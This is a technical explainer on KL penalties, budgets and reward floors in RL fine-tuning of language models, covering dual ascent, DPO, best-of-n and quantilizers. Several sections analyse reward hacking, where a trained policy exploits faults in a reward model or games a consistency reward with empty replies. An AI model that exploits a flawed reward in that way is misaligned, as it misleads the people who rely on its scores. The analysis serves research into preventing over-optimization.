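Values of β vary widely in practice. According to *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), β in work with GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, has fallen from 0.04 to 0.001, and several cases use no penalty. The stated reason is that when a rule checks answers against the truth, there is no learned reward model to exploit. But for a reward of 0 or 1, β = 0.04 and β = 0.001 have nearly the same optimum. Even at 0.04, the optimum multiplies the probability of a correct answer relative to an incorrect one by e²⁵, or about 70 billion.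 Any difference between training at the two values must therefore come mostly from the path training takes before it reaches the optimum.

The same paper rewards a model for answering reworded questions consistently, which the model could do by always giving the same empty reply. The paper kept a penalty of 0.05 where it had no correct answers to check against.

### Adjusting the penalty to hold a KL budget

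Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary. After each update t they computed a relative error and adjusted β:

e_t = clip( (KL(π_t‖π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

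The clip function limits the error to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the largest change possible in one update. At that rate, β takes 35 updates to double.

Moskovitz and colleagues point out that β then behaves like a Lagrange multiplier for the budget. The amount by which the divergence exceeds its limit is exactly the gradient that would be used to update a multiplier.

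However, the rule does not account for a slack budget, because it lowers β whenever the divergence is below the target. On the easy prompt with a target of 1.76 nats, even the filtered distribution has a divergence of only 0.11, so a policy that followed the optimum would never reach the target. β would fall by 2% at every update, and after 1,000 updates it would be less than a hundred-millionth of its starting value, which would eliminate the small preference for variety that a penalty provides.

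The controller also depends on the penalty working as intended. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that common code doesn't penalize the divergence it appears to. Programmers often estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers and let the software differentiate the estimate. Changing the policy affects the divergence through both the log-ratio of each answer and how often the policy produces that answer, but differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect.

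For the plain log-ratio, the first effect averages to zero, so the penalty adds only noise. In a small test problem, the divergence grew even though this term was meant to reduce it. An adaptive controller would keep raising β without bringing the divergence down.

A second estimate is popular because it varies less from sample to sample. Its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), so training converges to the optimal policy under that penalty instead of the tilted distribution. Tang and Munos list GRPO's published pseudocode as one place where such losses appear. A designer who calculates a matching β from the exponential formula and then trains with this loss will get a different policy from the one the formula describes.

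### Dual ascent on a reward floor

The corresponding method for a floor is dual ascent, which climbs the dual function by adjusting λ. The slope of that function is the floor minus the policy's average reward, so the update needs only a measured shortfall:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (c − E[r]))

Here η is a step size. The method trains the policy to maximize λ E[r] − KL(π‖π_ref), measures the average reward, updates λ and repeats. On the hard prompt, with a 90% floor, η = 4 and λ starting at 0, the first shortfall is 0.8, so λ rises to 3.2. The policy trained with that λ passes 73% of the time. The next two updates raise λ to 3.87 and 4.10, with pass rates of 84% and 87%, and λ approaches the solution of 4.39, where the pass rate is 90%. On the easy prompt the first shortfall is zero, so λ stays at 0.

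*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this approach to chatbots. The model maximizes helpfulness minus a KL penalty, while the average harmfulness of its replies must stay below a limit. The multiplier determines how heavily harm is penalized, and the KL penalty's weight, β, stays fixed.

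Even if training converges, the trained model may violate its constraint because training relies on estimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for not formally guaranteeing how likely the model is to satisfy its constraint, and uses a framework that does.

**Inequality and equality.** Huang and colleagues criticize earlier work for leaving the "max(0, ...)" out of the update. Suppose the reference passes 95% of the time and the floor is 90%. With the max, λ stays at zero. Without it, λ falls to −0.75, and training lowers the model's pass rate to exactly 90%, so it fails twice as often as the reference.

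An equality constraint is meant to hold a reward at a chosen value. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two proxy rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They made staying close to the original model the objective and tried both floors and exact targets for the two rewards. They chose these values using separate evaluation scores.

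With one reward and perfect training, a floor above the reference's score gives the same policy as an exact target, because exceeding the floor would require extra divergence. With two rewards, the policies can differ. Once a score reaches its floor, its multiplier can drop to zero, but training that raises the other score may also raise this one further. In these runs, the intent score kept rising past its floor, while exact targets held both scores approximately in place. But some combinations of exact targets are unreachable, such as a very high wording score with a very low intent score.

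**Bounded multipliers.** A large multiplier makes the training signal large and unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues passed each multiplier μ through a sigmoid, σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), whose value is always between 0 and 1. With a single floor, the reward has weight σ(μ) and fidelity has weight 1 − σ(μ). The ratio of these weights, e^μ, plays the role of λ. For the hard prompt's λ of 4.39, the weights are 0.81 and 0.19.

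The sigmoid keeps the two weights adding up to 1, but it doesn't limit their ratio. If the floor is infeasible, μ grows and the weight on fidelity still shrinks towards zero. For exact targets they used tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, so that training can also push a score down. They also found that the multipliers responded too slowly if the optimizer carried over much momentum from earlier updates, so a weight could stay high long after the policy had met its floor.

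A hard cap on λ limits the ratio. Slater's condition shows how high the cap needs to be. On the hard prompt, the filtered distribution exceeds the 90% floor by 0.1 and is 0.54 nats worse on the objective than the best policy that meets the floor. At the solution, λ is therefore at most 0.54/0.1 = 5.4, and a cap above that value doesn't change the solution. If the floor is infeasible, λ stops at the cap and the method becomes an ordinary penalty.

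### Oscillation

Training a large model to convergence for every value of λ takes a lot of compute, so most methods update λ after only a few training steps. This can make training oscillate. λ rises while the reward is below the floor, so it is at its highest when the reward reaches the floor, and it pushes the reward well past it. Then λ falls, fidelity dominates, and the reward drops below the floor again.

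Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, trained a simulated two-legged walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Training looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. This alternation was worst for limits in the middle of the possible range, because at either extreme one of the two goals dominates.

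A game with two numbers has the same structure. Let x be the amount by which the policy violates its constraint, and y the multiplier's distance above its best value. One side lowers xy by changing x, and the other raises it by changing y:

x ← x − ηy

y ← y + ηx

The solution is x = y = 0. But each step multiplies the distance from that point by √(1 + η²), which is always more than 1, so the pair spirals outwards. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the pair is at (−1.41, −0.85) after 100 steps.

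The average of those 100 positions is (−0.08, 0.24), which is much closer to the solution. This is because each step changes x by −ηy, so the average of y over T steps is (x_first − x_last)/(ηT). The average of x has a similar formula. With 10,000 steps of size 0.01, neither average can be more than 0.03 from zero, but the last position is still about 1.6 from the solution, no better than after the shorter run.

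Using an average of policies means picking a model at random from those saved during training. This mixture can satisfy an average constraint without being useful. The walker could keep its average height below the limit by walking upright half the time and lying down the other half, without ever walking in a crouch. Averaging the weights of the saved models doesn't work for deep networks either. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) also point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that developers normally deploy the last model.

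One of several ways to damp the spiral is to add k·x²/2 to the function that x minimizes, so that x moves by −η(y + kx). For k between 0 and 2, the spiral turns inwards as long as η is smaller than k. With k = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 2% per step in the long run.

A KL term adds curvature of this kind. In the floor problem the divergence is the objective, so its weight is always 1. In the budget problem its weight is the multiplier, which is zero when the budget is slack. The floor problem may therefore be easier to stabilize, although a simple game like this is not proof that the same holds for neural networks.

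The chatbot experiments fit this idea. Moskovitz and colleagues tested a third version that maximized the two scores while capping them. Its multipliers swung widely during training, and they blamed this instability for its weaker results.

Changing the multiplier update has the same effect. The usual update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the violation is growing. In the two-number game, a proportional term replaces y with y + kx in the update for x, which is the damped rule above. The derivative term can act before a violation occurs.

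Optimistic methods instead extrapolate, replacing each side's current gradient with twice that gradient minus the previous one, which bends the path towards the centre. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz and colleagues show that the two-number game reaches (0, 0) when both sides extrapolate, but not when only one does. Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate of a similar method reaches the optimum in constrained chatbot training if the policy can be any distribution. For a neural network, they prove only that the last iterate gets within a distance of the optimum that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

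### Finding the multiplier before training

Even if the best multiplier is known, fixing it and training once may not keep the walker within its limit. The walker's score is a plain sum of rewards with no KL term, so at the best multiplier several policies can tie for the highest combined score. Training may end at any of them, including ones that violate the limit. With a KL term, each multiplier has a single best policy, the tilted distribution, so fixing the right λ works, at least for an ideal policy.

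The dual function depends only on the reference, so a designer can find that λ before training begins. For a pass/fail reward, Dymetman suggests estimating the reference's pass rate from a batch of its answers and putting that estimate into the formula for λ. If the true pass rate is 10%, an estimate from 100 answers is typically off by about 3 percentage points. A designer aiming for 90% would then end up at 87% if the estimate was 13%, or 93% if it was 7%.

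Huang and colleagues did this for general scores, in a method they call optimal dualization. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a reference model with 7 billion parameters and scored them for helpfulness and safety. The dual function for their problem, with one safety constraint with margin b, is

D(λ) = β · E_prompt[ log E_ref[ exp( (r + λh)/β ) ] ]

where h is the safety score minus the reference's average and minus b. The function is smooth and convex in λ, so ordinary gradient descent finds its minimum quickly. The same scored responses serve for any margin or any β. They worked out multipliers for eight margins and trained a model with each. The measured safety improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly satisfied their constraints. Larger multipliers produced safer but less helpful models.

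The samples have to contain the outputs that training should make more common. If the reference passes a prompt once in 1,000 attempts, there is an 88% chance that 128 responses include no pass, and the floor then appears infeasible under the estimated dual function. Li and colleagues also caution that the calculation assumes training will produce the tilted distribution, which a neural network may be unable to represent. Dual ascent can correct for this because it measures the model that training has produced.

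### Primal-dual preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the tilted distribution to express the reward in terms of the policy. If π is the best policy for a reward r, then r(y) equals β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The model's log-ratios can therefore serve as rewards, and training adjusts them to predict people's choices.

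DPO usually applies the same β to every preference pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that this may be suboptimal and adjusts β for each pair, much as setting a separate floor for each prompt would give each prompt its own multiplier.

Constraints are harder to add. With a harm score c and a multiplier λ, the model should maximize r − λc, minus the KL penalty. But people have ranked some pairs by helpfulness and others by harm, and nobody has ranked any by the combination. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, solve this by rearranging the formula. They first train a model π_r on the helpfulness pairs with ordinary DPO. If π is the best policy for the combined score, then

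c(y) = (β/λ) · log( π_r(y)/π(y) ) + a constant for the prompt

Under this formula, a reply is harmful to the extent that the final model, π, makes it less likely than π_r, the model trained only for helpfulness. Du and colleagues can therefore fit π to the harm pairs directly. This saves memory because they train two models instead of the three that Safe RLHF needs. The formula divides by λ, so it doesn't apply when the harm limit is slack, but π_r is then already the solution.

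The method alternates between fitting π and updating the multiplier λ. People judge whether samples from the current model are safe, and λ rises or falls with the estimated harm, staying between zero and a cap. The method returns a model drawn at random from all K iterations, and the guarantee applies to that random choice. The loss in the objective and the violation of the limit both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, apart from errors that depend on the amount and coverage of the data.

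The experiments used two simpler versions. The first kept λ constant, at values from 1 to 4. The second started from the model trained at λ = 2 and updated λ during further training, using scores from an existing harm model instead of human judgements. Less than an hour of this training gave significantly better results than λ = 2 alone. Both versions beat every alternative on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with reward and harm models scoring the answers. On a separate set of safety prompts, a model trained with Safe RLHF did better, but that method needed much more memory.

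## Floors on every output and other measures of fidelity

A 90% floor on the average pass rate lets one output in ten fail. That is too many if a failing output deletes files or reveals a patient's name. The designer can instead require every output to pass. If the reference policy passes 10% of the time, this raises the smallest possible divergence from 1.76 to 2.30 nats. When scores are graded, requiring every output to meet the floor also changes which of the good outputs the policy prefers.

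### The closest policy that always passes

Let a again be the reference's pass rate and p* the filtered distribution, which gives each passing output the probability π_ref(y)/a. For any policy π that always passes, Dymetman shows that

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖p*) + log(1/a)

because π_ref(y) = a · p*(y) for every output that π can produce. The last term is the same for all such policies, and KL(π‖p*) is zero only if π is p*. The filtered distribution is therefore the closest of them, at a cost of −log a. Each halving of the pass rate adds only 0.69 nats, but if the reference never passes, no policy with a finite divergence meets the floor.

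With a pass/fail reward, a floor on the average and a floor on every output differ only in how many failures remain. With graded scores, a floor on the average also favors the highest-scoring outputs over other good ones. Suppose the reference is equally likely to produce outputs that score 1, 2 and so on up to 10. Requiring at least 9 every time leaves the 9s and 10s equally likely, so the average is 9.5 and the KL divergence from the reference is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. A tilted distribution reaches the same average with a divergence of 1.35 nats, but it produces a 10 two-thirds of the time and an 8 or less 11% of the time. A designer who trusts the score to separate bad outputs from good ones, but not good ones from the best, has a reason to accept the extra 0.26 nats.

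### Rejection sampling and best-of-n

The simplest way to sample from the filtered distribution is rejection sampling, which draws outputs from the reference until one passes. It is exact and needs no training, but it takes 1/a draws on average, where a is the fraction of the reference's outputs that pass. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, wanted GPT-2 to write texts that contain a chosen word. About one in 1,000 of its texts contains "amazing". The filtered distribution for that word has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from GPT-2, but rejection sampling would need about 1,000 draws for each text.

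Developers can do most of this work in advance by collecting passing outputs and training a model to imitate them. Some offline reinforcement learning methods similarly imitate recorded behaviour that earned a high return.

Best-of-n fixes the number of draws instead. It takes n outputs from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. To find its divergence, let u be the share of the reference's outputs that a given output beats. Under the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the ratio of the policy to the reference, which gives

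KL = E[log(n·uⁿ⁻¹)] = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

since log u averages −1/n under best-of-n. For n = 10 the result is 1.40 nats.

The formula is exact when no two outputs have the same score and no output has a noticeable probability. Otherwise it is an upper bound. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) traces the bound to work that assumed every output has a different score, an assumption that later work relaxed.

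With a pass/fail score, nearly all outputs tie, so the bound is loose. Best-of-10 from the 10% reference passes unless all ten draws fail, which gives a 65% pass rate at a KL divergence of 0.89 nats from the reference. If the sampler breaks ties at random, it preserves the proportions among passing outputs and among failing ones, so best-of-n is exactly a tilted distribution. Reaching a 90% pass rate takes 22 draws and the same 1.76 nats as the floor on the average, and some failures remain however large n is.

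Aminian and colleagues also study a softer version, which picks one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ r). As n grows, it approaches the tilted distribution. They found that it reduces over-optimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer filters by rank instead of by a fixed score. It samples from the top fraction q of the reference's actions, keeping their relative probabilities. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to picking the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the results and gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

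Let c(y) be the harm that an action does and the score leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. A quantilizer gives no action more than 1/q times its reference probability. Therefore

E_π[c] = Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (π_ref(y)/q) c(y) = E_ref[c]/q

Suppose one in a million of a human trader's plans would crash the market. If those plans were also the most profitable, a maximizer would pick one every time, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still pick one at most once in 100,000 times.

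The proof needs several assumptions:

- **Harm is never negative.** The post *when to use quantilization* points out that the original setting counts unmeasured effects only as costs. If half of the reference's actions do 1 unit of unmeasured good and the other half 1 unit of harm, the reference's average is zero, but the top tenth may consist entirely of harmful actions. A designer can get round this by counting harm from the best case. If the reference's text is coherent 99% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer's text is incoherent at most 10% of the time. If the reference manages only 80%, the bound is useless.
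- **An action does the same harm whoever takes it.** A trading plan may be harmless when one person uses it and dangerous when thousands of copies of a system do.
- **There is one decision.** Ten separate decisions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as under the reference. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Filtering whole plans brings the factor back to 10, but it requires a reference for whole plans.

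The bound is also only as good as the reference, since ten times a large harm is a larger one.

The quantilizer has the highest average score of any policy that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, because it gives the best actions all the probability this cap allows. The cap measures fidelity by the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) instead of KL. The objective and constraint can be swapped here too. If the designer sets a floor on the average score and minimizes the largest ratio, the solution is again a quantilizer.

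A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection. A policy with a KL divergence of 1.06 nats from the reference can raise the probability of the crash plans from one in a million to 10%. The 0.1-quantilizer has a larger divergence, 2.30 nats, but can raise that probability at most tenfold. Best-of-10 can also raise any action's probability at most tenfold, so it has the same bound on harm, but its choices beat 91% of the reference's actions on average, compared with 95% for the quantilizer.

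The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a fixed threshold and a uniform reference. It explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches the threshold, and stays there. If the observed reward is false in only a small fraction of states, the agent loses little on average. A maximizer could lose far more, because a single false reward is enough to mislead it.

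### Other divergences

The two directions of KL belong to a family called f-divergences:

D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(y) · f(π(y)/p(y))

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives KL(π‖p), and f(t) = −log t gives KL(p‖π). Total variation distance, with f(t) = |t − 1|/2, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², penalizes large ratios more heavily than KL, which makes it useful against reward errors.

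With a floor on every output, the solution depends much less on the measure of fidelity than it does with a floor on the average. Because f is convex, its average over the passing outputs is smallest when they all have the same ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), and only the filtered distribution gives them the same ratio. The filtered distribution is therefore the closest policy that always passes under any f-divergence that can be finite here, though under total variation other policies can tie with it. KL(π_ref‖π) can't distinguish between policies that always pass, because it is infinite for all of them.

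The choice of divergence matters again in training, where a network has to approximate the filtered distribution and may be unable to match it.

### How a shrinking penalty collapses

With a pass/fail reward, the total variation distance between the tilted and filtered distributions equals the tilted distribution's failure rate. For the reference that passes 10% of the time, this distance is 10% at β = 0.23 and 0.04% at β = 0.1.

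But a policy may be unable to represent these distributions, as in Dymetman's experiment with 27 sequences. Each sequence has three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first and last match. The reference passes about 35% of the time. The trained policy generates each symbol using only the one before it, so it has no access to the first when it generates the last. With so few sequences, Dymetman could compute every gradient exactly, which rules out sampling noise as an explanation.

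| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000, 111 and 222, together 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. The trained policy's entropy starts at about 3.1 near the reference and falls to 0.04, while the filtered distribution's entropy is about 2.0. The trained policy ends at a total variation distance of 0.67 from the filtered distribution, although another policy in the same class is only 0.37 away. The pattern was the same for eight randomly generated references.

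The restricted class explains only part of the collapse that Dymetman attributes to it. A policy in this class can pass every time only if the middle symbol determines the first. That leaves at most one passing sequence for each middle symbol, or three in all, with an entropy of at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The restriction therefore accounts for the loss of six of the nine passing sequences, but not for the loss of two more. A policy that keeps three sequences in their reference proportions passes as often as one that only produces 000, and it stays closer to the reference, so it scores higher on the penalized objective. The collapse from three sequences to one must come from gradient ascent getting stuck or moving too slowly, as happened when Dymetman trained a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly.

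Policies closer to the filtered distribution also have weaknesses. Dymetman fitted one by minimizing KL(p*‖π). It keeps all nine passing sequences, but its outputs pass only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference's. A restricted policy here can be reliable or varied but not both, and the divergence used in training largely determines which.

### Forward KL and supervised imitation

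The forward KL, KL(p‖π), averages over the outputs of the target p, while the reverse KL, KL(π‖p), averages over the outputs of the policy π. Training with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, with the tilted distribution as the target.

Supervised imitation minimizes the forward KL from the demonstrations' distribution to the policy, because raising the demonstrations' average log-probability lowers that KL by the same amount. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on a fixed set of the reference's passing outputs therefore minimizes KL(p*‖π).

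Forward KL to the filtered distribution is infinite if the policy gives any passing output zero probability, but it remains finite if the policy gives failing outputs some probability. Reverse KL to the filtered distribution is infinite if the policy gives any failing output some probability. Ordinary language models give every possible text some probability, so their reverse KL is always infinite and can't be minimized directly. A penalty with a positive β avoids this by using the tilted distribution as the target, which still gives failing outputs some probability.

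*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) compared four divergences while keeping each target fixed. In one task, GPT-2 had to write positive text under a KL penalty with β = 0.1. Reverse KL gave the most positive text but the least variety. Across the tasks, forward KL tended to give more variety but lower scores. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their midpoint, consistently gave a good balance. The ordering was much the same for models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

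In Go and colleagues' tasks that required a particular word, training on forward KL left the model further from the target than the other divergences did, even as measured by forward KL. They suspect that the training signal was noisy, because a sample that is much more likely under the target than under the policy receives a very large weight. When they tested targets that the network could represent exactly, variety under reverse KL fell sharply at first and then recovered, which suggests that the limits of the network contribute to the lasting loss of variety.

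### Distributional control

Khalifa and colleagues used the imitation-objective form for requirements on a whole collection of texts as well as on each one. They minimized KL(π‖π_ref) subject to

E_π[φᵢ] = μᵢ for each feature i

A feature φᵢ might be 1 if a text is about sports and 0 otherwise, and μᵢ is the average value the designer wants it to have. Setting μ = 1 for sports requires every text to be about sports, and setting μ = 0.5 for mentions of a female character requires half of the texts to contain one. The solution filters out texts that break an absolute requirement and tilts the probabilities of the rest by multiplying them by exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ).

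They estimated the multipliers λᵢ by reweighting samples from the reference until the features had the right averages. They then trained a network towards the resulting target distribution by minimizing forward KL. The samples came from an earlier version of the network, which they replaced only when the new one was closer to the target.

In one experiment, the reference was a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women, and the goal was 50%. For this single feature, λ = ln(0.926/0.074) ≈ 2.53, so a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman, with β ≈ 0.40, has the same solution as the 50% constraint. The trained model reached only about 36%. When every biography also had to be about a scientist, the share about scientists rose from 1% to 75%, and 29% were about women. The target distribution met both requirements by construction, so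 the shortfall came from the second step, fitting a network to it.

Khalifa and colleagues also ran 17 experiments in which every text had to pass a test, such as containing a certain word, and compared their method with Ziegler and colleagues' KL penalty. The penalty produced slightly more passing texts, but with less variety and less stable training. In one experiment, which aimed for very positive text, two texts made up 80% of the 10,000 samples from the model trained with the penalty. Khalifa and colleagues' method had not reached a 100% pass rate when training stopped.

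### Training towards the filtered distribution directly

Kruszewski and colleagues aimed at the filtered distribution with a family of divergences that runs from forward KL to reverse KL as a parameter α goes from 0 to 1. Apart from a constant, a sampled output earns

(p*(y)/π(y))^(1−α)

A failing output gets no reward, because p*(y) is zero. Suppose the policy has made a correct answer ten times as rare as it is in the filtered distribution. At α = 0.25, the answer gets 5.6 times the reward of one whose probability matches that distribution, so training makes it more common again. At α = 0.999, its reward is only 0.2% larger, and the method behaves almost like ordinary reinforcement learning on a pass/fail reward. Very rare answers could get enormous rewards at low α, so the researchers capped the rewards to keep training stable.

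They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and tested it on 200 new problems. Precision was how often a single attempt succeeded, and coverage was how often at least one of 256 attempts did. GRPO without a KL penalty improved precision, but the original model did better with 16 or more attempts per problem. On one problem, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. Training with α = 0.25 gave the best coverage of any method and also had higher precision than the original model. Training with α near 1 matched the precision of reinforcement learning, usually with better coverage.

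Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in their objective favored preserving variety. GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 is a fairer comparison. Its target is the tilted distribution, which passes more than 99% of the time even on a problem that the original model solves 1% of the time, so the target is almost the filtered distribution. GRPO with this penalty largely kept the original model's coverage, but α = 0.25 still did better. This is good evidence that the training divergence matters even when the targets nearly coincide, though it comes from one base model and one kind of task.

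The extra variety at low α comes with more failed attempts. These do little harm in theorem proving, because Lean rejects them and one correct proof is enough. A chatbot usually gives a user only one reply, and Kruszewski and colleagues warn that weaker adherence to a constraint could be more worrying for chatbots. Checking each reply before the user sees it would restore the floor on every output, but only if the test can run while the chatbot is in use.

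## What each form guarantees when the reward is wrong

A constraint holds at the solution even if the reward is wrong, but the value the objective will reach is not guaranteed. With a KL budget of 1.76 nats, the policy stays within 1.76 nats of the reference however poorly the proxy measures what the designer wants, but its reward isn't known in advance. With a 90% floor on the average proxy reward, the policy reaches at least 90%, but its divergence from the reference is as large as meeting the floor requires.

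A penalty fixes neither the reward nor the divergence, but it implies a limit on the divergence. The reference policy has zero divergence, so its penalized score equals its average reward. The best policy must score at least as high, so its average reward must exceed the reference's by at least β per nat of divergence. If the proxy reward lies between 0 and 1 and β is 0.23, the divergence is at most 1/0.23 ≈ 4.3 nats.

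The true reward doesn't appear in any of the three problems, so a guarantee about it needs an additional argument. For a budget, the argument is that policies that behave alike earn similar rewards. For a floor, the argument has to be that the proxy is accurate, which is in doubt.

### What a KL budget guarantees

Every value of the dual function was a lower bound on the divergence needed to reach a given reward. That is as true of the true reward R as of the proxy. For any t > 0 and any policy π,

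t · (E_π[R] − E_ref[R]) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(t(R − E_ref[R]))]

If R lies between 0 and 1, the last term is at most t²/8, a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma. Dividing by t leaves a limit of KL/t + t/8 on the gain, which is smallest at t = √(8·KL). The same argument applied to 1 − R limits the loss, so

|E_π[R] − E_ref[R]| ≤ √(KL/2)

This is a form of Pinsker's inequality. A budget of 0.02 nats keeps the average true reward within 0.1 of the reference's, whatever the proxy is, which is useful if the reference is already good. A budget of 1.76 nats limits the change to 0.94, which is almost no limit on a scale from 0 to 1. A sharper inequality wouldn't help much, because moving from a 10% pass rate to 90% took 1.76 nats, and by symmetry the same budget is enough to turn a policy that behaves well 90% of the time into one that does so 10% of the time.

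Pinsker's inequality gives the same limit for common and rare events, which is too generous for rare ones. The exact limits come from solving the two-outcome KL formula:

| Probability under the reference | Highest within 0.02 nats | Within 0.1 nats | Within 1.76 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5% | 26% | 90% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 8% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 35% |
| One in a million | 0.29% | 1.2% | 16% |

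Even a KL budget of 0.1 nats lets a failure that the reference produces once in 1,000 replies become 37 times as common. Gao and colleagues warned that very small but well-targeted changes could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

A limit on the average divergence across prompts also allows failures to cluster. The policy could match the reference on almost all prompts and diverge by 6.9 nats on each of the remaining 1.4%, which is enough to make an output certain when the reference gives it once in 1,000 times. All of these limits are relative to the reference, so they don't remove faults it has already learned from people.

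### What a reward floor guarantees

Suppose a chatbot's reference gives three kinds of reply to a prompt. Half are poor, 49.9% are good, and 0.1% exploit a fault in the reward model. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. The true reward is 1 for a good reply and 0 for the other two kinds. On the reference's replies, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, so the designer would have little reason to suspect a fault.

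| Setting | Average score | KL in nats | Good replies | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0 | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| Floor of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 80% | 3.5% |
| Floor of 2 | 2.00 | 3.09 | 47% | 51% |
| Budget of 1.76 nats | 1.55 | 1.76 | 66% | 30% |
| Penalty, β = 0.25 | 2.71 | 5.57 | 14% | 85% |

The floor of 0.9 works fairly well because good replies can reach it, and once the policy has met it, more exploits would only add divergence. But the floor doesn't rule out exploits, which are already 35 times as common as before. With a floor of 2, at least half of the policy's replies must be exploits, because good replies score only 1 and the average has to reach 2.

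A budget of 0.31 nats would have given the same policy as the floor of 0.9. A designer can choose the floor by checking what score some good replies earn, but choosing the budget requires knowing how far the policy has to move to behave well, which is harder to know before training.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the general pattern. If the score is a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature, tilting the distribution multiplies each probability by an exponential of that sum, so training amplifies the spurious feature along with the quality.

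If the designer caps scores at 1, exploits and good replies get the same score, and a penalty keeps them in their original ratio of 1 to 499. With β = 0.25, 98% of the replies are good and 0.2% are exploits. The budget of 1.76 nats can allow far more exploits. Avoiding every poor reply takes only 0.69 nats, which leaves enough room for a policy with 26% exploits to get the highest possible average score.

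The cap turns the score into a pass/fail test. The penalty and the floor then raise the probability of every passing output by the same factor, which increases the share of passing outputs without changing their average quality. If passing outputs are better than failing ones on average under the reference, neither form can lower the true reward at its exact solution. Over-optimization of a pass/fail test can come only from a slack budget or from training that collapses onto a few passing outputs, which may be bad.

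### Measurements of over-optimization

The three-reply example has a curve like the one that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022, with GPT-3 models and a reward model of 6 billion parameters standing in for human judges. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true reward:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

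Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the KL penalty. The best-of-n formula, fitted to data with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves bent down later.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, where R = α²/(4β), and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, where R = βd. The true reward falls back to the reference's level at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at e² ≈ 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. So a designer who knows the peak only roughly loses less by overshooting it a little than by ignoring it.

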